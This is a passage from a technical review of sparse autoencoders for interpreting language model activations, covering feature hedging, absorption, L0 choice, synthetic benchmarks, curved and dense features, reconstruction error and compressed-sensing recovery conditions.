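In the independent case, the constant vector contained 0.2 of feature 2, as the formula predicts. In the nested case, the share is slightly above 0.2 because the encoder also picks up feature 2, so the latent fires more strongly when both features are present. Accounting for this stronger firing gives a share of 0.24.

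A strong L1 penalty helped only when the features were positively correlated. In that case, an encoder that includes feature 2 also fires when feature 2 occurs alone, which adds to the penalty. Nesting and negative components don't add to the penalty this way, because a nested child never occurs alone and a negative component never makes the latent fire more often.

*Feature Hedging* also gives the loss of a single latent when a parent is present alone on 30% of inputs and with its child on 10%, the same frequencies as in the absorption example. With or without an L1 penalty, the loss is lowest when the latent mixes the parent and child directions. The best mixture, about a₁ + 0.3a₂, lowers the mean squared error from 0.10 to 0.07.

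With two latents, the autoencoder recovered the features perfectly whether they were positively or negatively correlated, even with a weak penalty. So correlation alone does not prevent recovery if the dictionary is wide enough. For nested features, however, adding latents replaces hedging with absorption.

A Matryoshka autoencoder, whose early latents must reconstruct the input without the rest, makes the opposite tradeoff. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that this design learned separate directions for planted parents and children, while an ordinary autoencoder mixed them. In the example with 40% and 10%, if the first level contained only the parent's latent, absorption would make that level output nothing on the 10% of inputs that contain both features, raising its mean squared error from 0.1 to 0.2. Training therefore discourages absorption,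 but a level with one latent is itself a narrow autoencoder, so it hedges.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tried to make the two errors cancel, since hedging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder and absorption subtracts some. They planted a parent with three children, each present in 15% of the parent's appearances, and varied the weight of the first level in the loss. At a weight of 0.25, the autoencoder was nearly perfect. When the children had frequencies of 2%, 20% and 50%, no single weight worked for all three. At the best weight, the parent's latent still contained some of the most common child and was partly suppressed by the rarest.

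### A wrongly chosen L0

A dictionary with one latent per feature can still learn the wrong features if too few latents are allowed to fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed this with perpendicular features, which ruled out interference as the cause. In their smallest experiment, five features were each present on 40% of inputs, an average of two at a time, and one of them was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then initialized another autoencoder with the true dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that dictionary, and the latents for the other four features each mixed in some of the correlated feature. When the correlations were negative, those latents mixed in a negative amount of it.

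The reason is the same as in hedging. No latent fires for some of the features present, so the latents that do fire reduce the error by including the expected amount of the missing features. *Sparse but Wrong* proves that when L0 is below its true value, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the reconstruction error.

A larger experiment had 50 features in 100 dimensions with random correlations, and an average of 11 features were present at a time. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but with an L0 of 5, all of them were mixtures of features. The incorrect dictionary learned at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare autoencoder designs by their reconstruction error at equal L0. If that L0 is too low,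 a perfect dictionary would score worse than an incorrect one.

The mistake is also hard to undo. The autoencoder recovered the features when its L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training, but many latents remained wrong when the L0 rose from 2 to 11. JumpReLU, which does not fix the L0 directly, was less sensitive, as its L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalties.

With real activations, nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore suggest measuring the average absolute cosine between pairs of learned directions. Mixtures of the same features point in similar directions, so this average should be lowest when the learned directions mix features least. In the experiment with 50 features, it was lowest at an L0 of 11. However, the planted directions were perpendicular, which favors this measure.

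### A benchmark with 16,384 features

Each of these toy experiments isolates one cause. *SynthSAEBench*, the benchmark from earlier sections, combines these causes at a larger scale. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate each of its activations in four steps.

1. For each of the 16,384 features, the generator draws a number from a normal distribution and marks the feature as present if the number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds set the features' frequencies, which follow a power law from 40% down to 0.05%. The numbers are weakly correlated, so some features tend to occur together.
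2. Each present feature gets a value that averages between 4 and 5, depending on the feature.
3. The generator applies 128 trees of nested features, which contain 10,880 features in total. Each parent has four children, down to three levels below the root. A child is removed if its parent is absent, and only one child of the same parent can remain. The child's value is then scaled up or down with the parent's.
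4. The activation is the sum of the present features' directions in 768 dimensions, multiplied by their values, plus a small constant vector.

On average, 34 features are present. The generator raises the initial probabilities of nested features to make up for those removed in step 3.

The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features. The benchmark can therefore produce both hedging and absorption. The scaling in step 3 makes absorption especially easy because the child's value rises and falls with the parent's. The ratio between them varies little, so one merged direction can represent both quite accurately.

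Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs on 200 million activations each, at L0 settings from 15 to 45. Matryoshka had the best MCC and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88, but its explained variance was poor. Matching pursuit had the highest explained variance but poor recovery. JumpReLU and BatchTopK fell between those two and were almost equal. For every design, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision.

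A perfect score is possible with 4,096 latents. Chanin built a reference autoencoder from the first 4,096 true directions and the exact feature values, which has an MCC and F1 of 1 by construction. Linear probes, which are trained on labels showing when each feature is present, are a more realistic comparison. They averaged an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. A probe has the same form as the encoder of one latent, so the encoder's form does not explain why the best autoencoder scores only 0.88.

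The probes also did better than the earlier estimate of linear reading errors in 768 dimensions would suggest. That estimate assumed random directions and used each feature's own direction as its probe. A trained probe can instead have less overlap with the directions of the most frequent features, which cause much of the interference.

Matryoshka's lead fits the account of absorption. Most of the planted features belong to trees, and the early levels need parent latents that fire whether or not a child is present. Reconstruction is worse as a result, because every absorbed parent would free a latent to represent something else. But this explanation remains untested on the benchmark. Matryoshka also led when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the trees deeper or changed the correlations, but they list no variation without trees.

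Korznikov and colleagues also tested four designs on this benchmark and found a different ranking. They measured the average nearest cosine between true and learned directions.

| Design | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Nearest cosine, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | Nearest cosine, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
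| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka's last place here conflicts with the original ranking, but TopK's lead does not, because TopK was not among the five designs originally compared. Training details may account for part of the difference in Matryoshka's results. Matryoshka autoencoders had many dead latents at low L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added a separate loss for each level to revive them, which improved recovery. This explanation is less likely at an L0 of 100. Until someone runs both versions under the same conditions, the benchmark does not establish that Matryoshka is the better design in general.

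### How matching pursuit exploits interference

To see how overlap affects matching pursuit, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between directions. With more overlap, the other designs explained less of the variance, as expected, but matching pursuit explained more while its MCC and F1 fell.

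A dictionary can do this without the true features. An earlier section estimated how well a random dictionary can reconstruct an arbitrary vector if each latent is chosen to fit what the previous ones left over. By the same calculation, 25 latents chosen from 4,096 random directions capture about half of the vector's squared length in 256 dimensions, but only about 11% in 1,536. In a small space, some unused direction always points roughly towards the remainder, and matching pursuit can pick it whether or not the corresponding feature is present.

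A wider spread of feature values also had opposite effects on directions and firing, raising MCC for every design and lowering F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that strong activations make a direction easier to learn, while weak ones are hard to distinguish from interference. Varied values may also discourage absorption, because one merged direction cannot fit a parent and child whose proportions vary. Surprisingly, the plain L1 autoencoder had the best MCC when the spread was large.

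### Inference and learning as natural gradient flow

A more powerful encoder may not always do harm, despite matching pursuit's failure. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) reported better results from a different iterative method, BeFOND, which has no encoder matrix. For each input, BeFOND assigns every latent a probability of being active, then repeatedly adjusts these probabilities to explain the activation without moving them too far from how often each latent is usually active.

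During these steps, latents with overlapping directions suppress one another. Vafaii and colleagues compare this to wet grass, which rain or a sprinkler could explain. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely. BeFOND can therefore drop an early guess when another latent explains the same evidence better, whereas matching pursuit keeps every latent it has picked. When Vafaii and colleagues removed the interactions between latents, recovery fell, and the drop grew with overlap.

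Ordinary gradient descent learns rare features slowly because a feature contributes to updates of its direction only on the inputs that contain it. If the frequency of feature i is proportional to 1/√i, the slowest of 16,384 directions takes at least √16,384 = 128 times as long as the fastest to improve by the same relative amount. The learning rule addresses this with a natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's probabilities instead of its parameters. Under simplified conditions, the model then learns all features at the same speed.

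With 4,096 latents, BeFOND had a higher MCC than BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka at every level of overlap tested, and no dead latents. With 16,384 latents, one for each planted feature, it also had the highest F1, including for the rarest quarter of features.

These scores do not separate nested features from others, and the method does not rule out absorption. BeFOND's model treats latents as independent, so a parent and child that are both present still take more bits to describe than one merged latent. If the parent has a frequency of 40% and the child 10%, the entropy, which is the average number of bits needed to state which latents are active, is about 6% lower for the merged dictionary. The difference was 20% when counting active latents, so using entropy weakens the incentive for absorption but does not remove it.

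### Composed features and the choice of true features

An autoencoder can also merge features that are not nested. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) used two pairs of features, analogous to two colors and two shapes. Every input had one color and one shape. A toy network stored the four features in two dimensions, with the colors in opposite directions along one axis and the shapes in opposite directions along the other. Autoencoders trained on its activations mostly learned the diagonal directions, which represent combinations such as "red circle". Varying the penalty and the learning rate over a factor of 100 did not reliably prevent this.

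Again, the wrong dictionary needs less total activation. If the color and the shape both have value 1, the true dictionary uses two latents with a total activation of 2, while the diagonal dictionary uses one latent at √2. If the two values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, exact reconstruction needs an average total of 1 with the true directions and 0.94 with the diagonals.

Anders and colleagues then made 75% of the inputs contain only a color or only a shape. The autoencoders found the true features more often, but still not reliably. The penalty cannot fully explain the remaining failures, because it now favors the true directions. With independent values, their average total activation is about 0.63, compared with 0.77 for the diagonals. The autoencoders that learned combinations probably got stuck in a poor local minimum. One reader of the work suspected that having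 so few dimensions made this more likely.

The example is also unusual because it has as many combinations as features. With n colors and n shapes, there are n² combinations but only 2n features, so a dictionary of limited size cannot hold all the combinations as n grows. Anders and colleagues expected autoencoders to recover the true features when n is large, except perhaps for pairs that almost always occur together.

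Another reader questioned whether the original result was a failure. The autoencoder receives only points in a plane, and many sets of directions can describe the same points. Nothing in the data identifies the set the researchers had in mind. A third reader added that the data in the first two experiments vary most along the diagonals, which makes the diagonals the more natural description.

The objection applies to absorption as well. A generator could have two features that never occur together, one with direction a₁ on 30% of inputs and one with direction a₁ + a₂ on 10%. It would produce the same activations as the parent and child in the first example. For this generator, the merged dictionary is the true one, and a dictionary with a₁ and a₂ would count as a failure. The score then depends only on which features the researcher declared to be true.

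More varied data can remove this ambiguity. If the parent's and child's values vary independently, their joint activations fill a two-dimensional region, which a single merged latent cannot reconstruct exactly. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues requires this kind of variety.

Anders replied that learning combinations would still be a problem in language models. If an autoencoder had separate latents for the word "the" in many different contexts, it would be hard to recover a general feature for "the" from them. This assumes that the model has such a feature, which Anders was not sure of.

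Researchers can test which description matches a trained network's computation. For "short", Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues switched off the latent that had absorbed "starts with S", and Gemma-2-2B became much less confident about the word's first letter. When they removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent before switching it off, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore uses this direction for "short" too, and someone who relied on the general "starts with S" latent would miss it. This test can't be run on a generator, because no later layer uses its activations.

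## Whether language model activations are sparse sums of fixed directions

The recovery theorems assume that every activation is a sparse sum of fixed feature directions, with little or nothing left over. Planted data have this form by construction, but each part of the assumption could be false for a language model.

### Probing and steering

Much of the evidence for fixed directions comes from linear probes and steering, in which researchers add a direction to the activation and check whether the output changes to match. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence of one-dimensional representations for the truth of statements, the latitude and longitude of places, people's birth years and the pieces on an Othello board.

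Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, steered the language model Llama-3.1-8B as it completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Adding a direction that separates late from early times moved the predicted time 1.1 hours later, and adding its counterpart for early times moved it 1.8 hours earlier. A random direction of the same length moved it by less than 0.03 hours.

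A successful linear probe is weaker evidence for x = Az than it seems. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the line already contains. A linear probe predicted this count with an R² of 0.985. But the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. Part of the curve resembles a corkscrew, and a linear probe can predict position along a corkscrew from height alone, without detecting the turns.

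The model uses these six dimensions. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activation's position in them with the average position for a different count, the model broke the line in a different place. They argue that the curve is a compromise between a single direction, which would make neighboring counts hard to tell apart, and 150 perpendicular directions, which would take up too many dimensions.

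### Circles of days and months

Engels and colleagues looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. To find candidates, they grouped the latents of sparse autoencoders by the similarity of their directions and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the reconstructions from three groups formed circles, with the days of the week in order on one, the months on another and the years of the 20th century on the third.

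They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

A circle of seven points is still consistent with x = Az, because seven ordinary features would produce the same points if each day had its own direction and only one day were present at a time. The two descriptions differ in whether positions between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggests that the circle represents time continuously.

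Gupta and colleagues found little support for this in Llama-3.1-8B:

- Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much.
- Steering halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours.
- When they moved the activation steadily around the circle in an early layer, the later layers and the output responded in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between.
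- In 32,799 excerpts of web text, the activations formed seven clusters once they had subtracted the shift that each context causes for all seven days alike.

They also varied how certain a sentence was about the day, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The activation mostly stayed close to the direction of one of the two days. When the sentence was evenly split between the two days, the activation was 21 to 27% closer to the center than when the sentence was certain. A one-dimensional feature with a lower value would behave the same way.

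Days of the week are a favorable case for separate directions because there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues did not test concepts that vary continuously, such as color. The steps also come partly from the model's predictions of the day names, although a weaker pattern remained with those predictions removed.

### How correlated features can form a circle

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show why separate features might form a circle. They planted 10,000 features, each recording whether a common word occurs in a passage of Wikipedia text, and trained an autoencoder to compress them into 1,000 dimensions. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, although each month was a separate binary feature.

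The circle comes from the correlations between months. January occurs with February and December more often than with August. A linear autoencoder loses the least information by keeping the directions along which the data vary most. If the correlation between two months depends only on their distance in the calendar, these directions are waves around the calendar, and the two slowest waves, a sine and a cosine, place the months on a circle. The autoencoder with a ReLU learned the same arrangement. A linear decoder could still recover the individual months with an R² of 0.98. With more dimensions, the months became nearly perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

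A circle alone therefore does not prove that a feature is multidimensional, but correlations cannot explain every such shape. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the compass direction from one US city to another, with each pair of cities appearing only once. No cities were correlated, yet the network's representations contained a map. Keeping only the map's two coordinates lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%. They call such features value-coding because the network depends on their numerical values, whereas a presence-coding feature only marks whether something is there.

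Value-coding features still fit x = Az. The map has one direction for latitude and one for longitude, and even the curve of character counts is a sum of six directions with suitable values. But these features are not sparse, since every city has both coordinates. Without sparsity, other pairs of axes, such as north-east and north-west, would describe the map just as well.

The circle may also play a smaller part in calendar arithmetic than it first appeared. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from such a question into an ordinary addition problem, the model usually answered 14 or 114. The same 28 neurons in layer 18 take part in sums of months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The circle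 of months appears at the end of the prompt only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has computed the sum.

The model represents the sum by sines and cosines with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, so it adds using circles other than the circle of months. The features involved are therefore still not one-dimensional. This is also compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, because later layers can still get the month mentioned in the question from the circle of months.

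### Autoencoders trained on planted shapes

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) planted shapes instead of directions. They used 48 shapes: six each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each shape lies in its own random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. An activation is the sum of one random point from each of four shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents and an L0 between 3 and 25 on two million such activations.

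An autoencoder captures a shape if a few latents, as many as the shape has coordinates, reconstruct all of it. For a circle, this means two latents. The results depended on L0:

- With too few active latents, unrelated shapes shared latents, and no compact group reconstructed any one shape.
- At an L0 of about 4, which is also the number of shapes present, capture was best.
- With many active latents, each shape was spread over a large and partly redundant set, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution.

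When an autoencoder does not capture a shape, its latents can still tile it, with each latent responding to one region. On a continuous circle, seven evenly spaced directions explain about 94% of the variance if only the nearest one fires and its activation is chosen to minimize error. Twenty directions explain about 99%. Rotating all the directions by the same angle does not change these figures, so the data do not determine the directions. Two training runs can therefore learn completely different latents that describe the circle equally well.

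The 48 shapes have at most 126 coordinates in total, so there is no superposition in the sense of more coordinates than the 128 available dimensions. A fixed linear map could separate all the shapes almost exactly. The autoencoders diluted them anyway, so overlap between too many features cannot explain the dilution. However, the criterion for capture is too strict for some shapes. Latent values are non-negative, so reaching every point in a plane takes at least three latents, and two cannot reconstruct a circle around zero.

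Bhalla and colleagues tested five autoencoder designs on Llama-3.1-8B, and all five diluted the shapes examined, which included days, years, colors and temperatures. The shapes required far more latents than coordinates, so the strict criterion is not the main cause. On the curve for years, some latents responded to the last digit and fired every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Individual latents matched poorly across autoencoders, but each autoencoder's latents taken together gave nearly the same position for an activation on a given shape.

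Bhalla and colleagues also tried to identify which latents belong to the same shape. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, did not work for colors, temperatures and days. Grouping them by whether they tend to fire together or separately worked better. The search by Engels and colleagues may therefore have missed many multidimensional features, so the small number it found does not show that they are rare.

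### The number of active features

The researcher sets the L0 of a trained autoencoder, directly or through the sparsity penalty, so it does not measure k. Bhalla and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B with 64, 128 and 256 active latents, and these explained 85.2%, 86.1% and 86.2% of the variance. The curve would be this flat if 64 features were enough, but also if the learned directions were wrong in ways that extra latents cannot repair.

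Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude the opposite, that most commonly used autoencoders have too low an L0. They base this on the average cosine between learned directions, the measure from their toy experiments. On language models, the L0 that scored best on this measure also gave the best results when they predicted known properties of text from a few latents. This evidence is indirect, since poor dictionaries could affect both measures.

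The number of active features, k, depends on the dictionary. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's dictionary, ten latents cover the curve that represents character counts, and about two are active at a time. To describe the same activations, a dictionary with one direction per count would need one active feature, and a set of coordinate axes would need six.

Compressed sensing can at least tell us how many active features a layer has room for. Suppose a layer with 2,304 dimensions, like the one in Gemma-2-2B that Korznikov and colleagues studied, represents a million features with random directions. The rules from earlier sections then give these limits:

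| Rule | Largest number of active features |
|---|---|
| Coherence guarantee, with the lowest possible coherence | 24 |
| Linear reading with one threshold, typical inputs | 36 |
| k log(m/k), constant set to two | 130 |
| Basis pursuit, typical inputs | 190 |
| k log(m/k), constant set to one | 280 |

Basis pursuit with the true directions would usually recover the feature values if k were 80, the lowest L0 that Korznikov and colleagues used on this layer, but would usually fail if k were 320, their highest. The number of features matters less, because the limit on k depends on it only logarithmically. The limit would be about 305 with 100,000 features and about 140 with ten million. So to tell whether this layer's feature values are recoverable, we need an estimate of k that does not come from the autoencoder's own settings. Even a k of 80 would be too large for an encoder that applies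 one threshold to a linear reading.

### Latents that fire on much of the text

Some latents are not sparse. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes several that appeared repeatedly in autoencoders for GPT-2 small. One fires on about 40% of tokens (words or word fragments) and becomes stronger later in the text. Another fires on about 35% and is stronger towards the beginning. A third fires on about 20% and responds to repetition.

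Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, showed that dense latents in Gemma 2 2B reflect a signal in the activations rather than an artifact of training. They counted a latent as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. When they removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left, it learned hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of sparse latents, the new autoencoder learned dense latents again.

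Most of the densest latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. The paper on GPT-2 suggested that the less dense latent in such a pair only cancels false firings of the other, and that this is a symptom of failed optimization. Sun and colleagues argue instead that the two latents together represent one line, as we would expect for a feature with both positive and negative values. Their retraining experiment shows that the line matters, but it doesn't show what each half means.

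Several dense latents have a recognizable role. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others relate to parts of speech or to the first letter of the next word. When Sun and colleagues removed one pair of latents, the model's predictions became more certain. The effect was much smaller when they held the layer's normalization fixed. The model apparently uses the pair's direction to control how confident its output is.

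One group of dense latents may violate the assumption of fixed directions. A pair of these latents seemed to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from press conferences in another. Sun and colleagues steered along such pairs and had a language model judge which side the resulting text resembled. The judge called 2 to 5% of cases unclear when it saw examples from the same text, and 53 to 80% when the examples came from other texts. The model may use the direction to mark whatever topic is current, but Sun and colleagues could not rule out that the direction has one general meaning that is hard to put into words.

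### What the reconstruction leaves out

The autoencoders that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1-8B mostly explained 84 to 89% of the variance. When 15% of the variance is unexplained, the typical error is about 39% (√0.15) as long as the activation, measured from the average activation. If 100 perpendicular features of equal strength made up the other 85%, each would contribute a vector about 9% as long as the activation, so the error would be about four times as long as any single feature's contribution.

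Error of this size would matter little if it pointed in random directions, but much more if it had structure. In 4,096 dimensions, the component of a random error along any one feature's direction would typically be about 0.6% of the activation's length, well below 9%.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found a lot of structure in the errors of autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, where the error is the part of an activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. A linear function of the activation predicted 70 to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. This rules out noise of constant size, which would be about equally long on every input. A linear map from the activation also explained 15 to 72% of the variance in the error vector itself. Larger autoencoders had most of their error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

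The predictable part of the error may be consistent with x = Az. If the dictionary is too small, the features it lacks will show up in the error, and a linear map can pick up some of them. This part shrinks as the dictionary grows. The rest of the error is harder to reconcile with x = Az. A larger dictionary should miss fewer features, but in the middle layers, the share of variance that neither the autoencoder nor the linear map explains stayed about the same as the dictionaries grew with L0 fixed.

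A weak encoder could also cause such an error. To test this, the researchers replaced the encoder with an iterative method that chooses the latents separately for each input. The unpredictable part of the error fell only slightly. It fell more when they added a linear prediction from an earlier layer's autoencoder, so it contains information already present at that layer. New autoencoders trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed it less well than those trained on the predictable part did theirs, and their latents were harder to interpret.

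The model uses what the reconstruction leaves out. When Engels, Smith and Tegmark replaced the activations with reconstructions, the model became worse at predicting text, and both parts of the error contributed to the damage in proportion to their size. According to their review of earlier work, researchers disagree about how harmful these errors are. In one experiment, the errors did more damage than random changes of the same length. In later experiments, they did about as much damage as changes in the direction from one real activation to another. Autoencoder errors may therefore be about as harmful as other changes that resemble real differences between inputs.

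Shi and colleagues report a similar problem in explaining a model's behavior through latents. In the small model Pythia-70M, about 100 latents accounted for most of its performance on subject-verb agreement. But the calculation also included the reconstruction errors as components, and nobody had interpreted those. Removing them from the main sequence of layers severely disrupted the model, so the explanation depended on them.

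### Consequences for the theorems

Recovery worsens gradually as k grows. Basis pursuit fails on more inputs as k rises past its threshold, but training can still find the directions beyond that point, as TopK did on the data of Korznikov and colleagues. By contrast, the coherence guarantee covers at most 24 active features in the example with 2,304 dimensions, so it doesn't apply to an activation with 80.

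Some results also weaken gradually as the remainder grows. The guarantee for basis pursuit that uses the restricted isometry property limits the error in the values to a multiple of the remainder's length, whatever the remainder's structure. With a remainder 39% as long as the activation, that limit is too loose to be of much use. The results of Arora and colleagues and of Gribonval and colleagues allow noise when learning directions, but only noise unrelated to the features. The uniqueness theorems of Hillar and Sommer, Spielman and colleagues, and Peng and colleagues require exact reconstruction, so strictly they do not apply to these activations.

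A few dense features are easier to handle. Twenty of them would span less than 1% of 2,304 dimensions, and one could remove their subspace before looking for sparse features. If they stay in the dictionary as opposite pairs, the spark condition fails even for one active feature, because the two directions in a pair sum to zero. Treating each pair as a single feature with positive and negative values avoids this, but then the theorems that require non-negative values no longer apply.

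Curved features cause the most serious failure. If the ten directions that cover the character counts lay exactly in their six-dimensional subspace, any seven of them would be linearly dependent. The spark of the whole dictionary would then be at most 7, so the spark condition would allow at most three active features, however many dimensions the layer had. The condition proposed by Nelson and colleagues is less affected because it applies only to combinations of features that occur in the data, and most pairs of character counts never occur together.

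The theorems compare a learned dictionary with a true one, so they don't apply to a continuous curve, which has no true set of separate directions. The data can still determine the curve's subspace, just as they determine the plane of two features that always occur together but not the features' individual directions. Bhalla and colleagues prove that if a dictionary contains directions that span a shape's subspace and has low enough coherence, a good reconstruction of the shape must rely almost entirely on those directions. The coherence requirement is the same as in the earlier guarantee, with the number of the shape's coordinates in place of k. The proof uses an idealized method for choosing the latents and assumes that training has already found suitable directions.

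## Whether the directions and their co-occurrence meet the theorems' conditions

Even if every activation were an exact sparse sum of fixed directions, the recovery theorems would also require that the directions not overlap too much and that the features occur in varied combinations. Researchers can arrange both conditions in planted data, but in a language model they can only look for evidence that they hold.

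### Testing the restricted isometry property

Coherence can be computed by comparing pairs of directions, but the restricted isometry property (RIP) is a condition on larger sets of them. With 34 of 16,384 features active at once, testing RIP directly would mean checking about 10¹⁹⁰ sets of 68 directions.

There is probably no efficient way to test whether any given matrix has the restricted isometry property. Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues (2012) prove in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* that an efficient test exists only if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Few computer scientists believe this. The proof starts from the known hard problem of deciding whether some K columns of a matrix are linearly dependent.

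1. Shrink the matrix until it cannot lengthen any vector. This does not affect which columns are dependent, and the upper half of RIP now holds automatically.
2. Choose δ so close to 1 that the lower half of RIP fails only if some combination of at most K columns is exactly zero.
3. An efficient test for RIP would then also solve the problem of dependent columns.

This proof uses a δ far closer to 1 than anyone would want in practice. *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2017) extends the result to every δ between 0 and 1, even if approximate answers are acceptable. *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property* (2012) proves that computing the smallest valid δ is also NP-hard. These results concern the worst case, so some matrices could still be easy to test. *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property*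 (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2020) gives evidence that the test is also hard on average for random Gaussian matrices, once the sets are much larger than √d. In 768 dimensions √d is about 28, so sets of 68 are above it.

In compressed sensing, engineers usually don't need to test whether a matrix satisfies the restricted isometry property (RIP), because they draw the matrix at random and a theorem shows that almost all random matrices satisfy it. The same reasoning applies to planted features with random directions, but not to a language model, whose directions come from training.

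It is easier to show that RIP fails. If two unit-length directions have cosine c, combining them with coefficients 1/√2 and −1/√2 gives a vector with squared length 1 − c. The squares of the coefficients sum to 1, so the RIP constant is at least |c|. A single pair of features with a cosine above 0.41 would rule out the guarantee for basis pursuit with noise.

However, this requires two true directions, and researchers have only the directions a dictionary has learned. The learned dictionary's coherence can be higher than the true coherence, because absorption creates overlap between perpendicular features, or lower, because the dictionary lacks some of the features that overlap. For the embedding model gemini-embedding-2, Peng and colleagues compared 22 latents that detect words starting with "a" or with particular two-letter prefixes such as "ab". The median cosine between these latents'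 directions was 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents and 0.008 in one of 131,072. Random directions in the model's 3,072 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.018 in size, so the same model appears to have clear overlap between these features in the smaller dictionary and none in the larger one.

### Overlap between related features

Similar directions in a learned dictionary may come from perpendicular features in the model. Suppose a model has perpendicular features for animals, dogs and cats, all of equal strength. It then represents a text about a dog as the sum of the animal and dog directions, and a text about a cat as the sum of the animal and cat directions. These two sums have a cosine of 0.5, so a dictionary that learns them instead of the separate features will look coherent.

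Peng and colleagues use this idea to explain why Anthropic's researchers found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge in a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. On this account, each of the three directions includes a general San Francisco feature. The result for words starting with "a" fits this explanation, but nobody has tested the explanation on the Claude dictionary.

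The model's own directions may also overlap, because overlap can be useful. Suppose feature 2 occurs only with feature 1, and their directions have a positive cosine c. The inner product with a₁ is then z₁ + cz₂. The cz₂ term appears only when feature 1 is present, so it strengthens a correct reading of feature 1 and never causes a false one. Overlap does make feature 2 harder to read, because the inner product with a₂ is cz₁ when feature 1 occurs alone, but a threshold can remove this error if c is small. In the earlier experiment with months, the network gave neighboring months similar directions when it had few dimensions and nearly perpendicular ones when it had more. Training can therefore favor overlap between features that occur together, which are already the hardest to separate.

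A condition such as the spark condition applies to the whole dictionary, but breaking it may harm only the features involved. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) planted 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had unrelated directions, and the other twenty all lay in one plane. As with the triangle of directions, the spark condition then allows only one active feature at a time, but eight were active. TopK autoencoders still recovered the eighty unrelated features almost perfectly. The latents for the other twenty matched no planted feature well, and each had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another training run. The runs agreed much better on the plane than on the directions within it.

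### Which combinations of features text contains

Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires every set of k features to occur, but no dataset could include every set when 34 features out of thousands are active. The theorems that assume random combinations need far less data, but features in text do not combine randomly. For example, a headline about a Wimbledon final involves tennis, a tournament and England at once.

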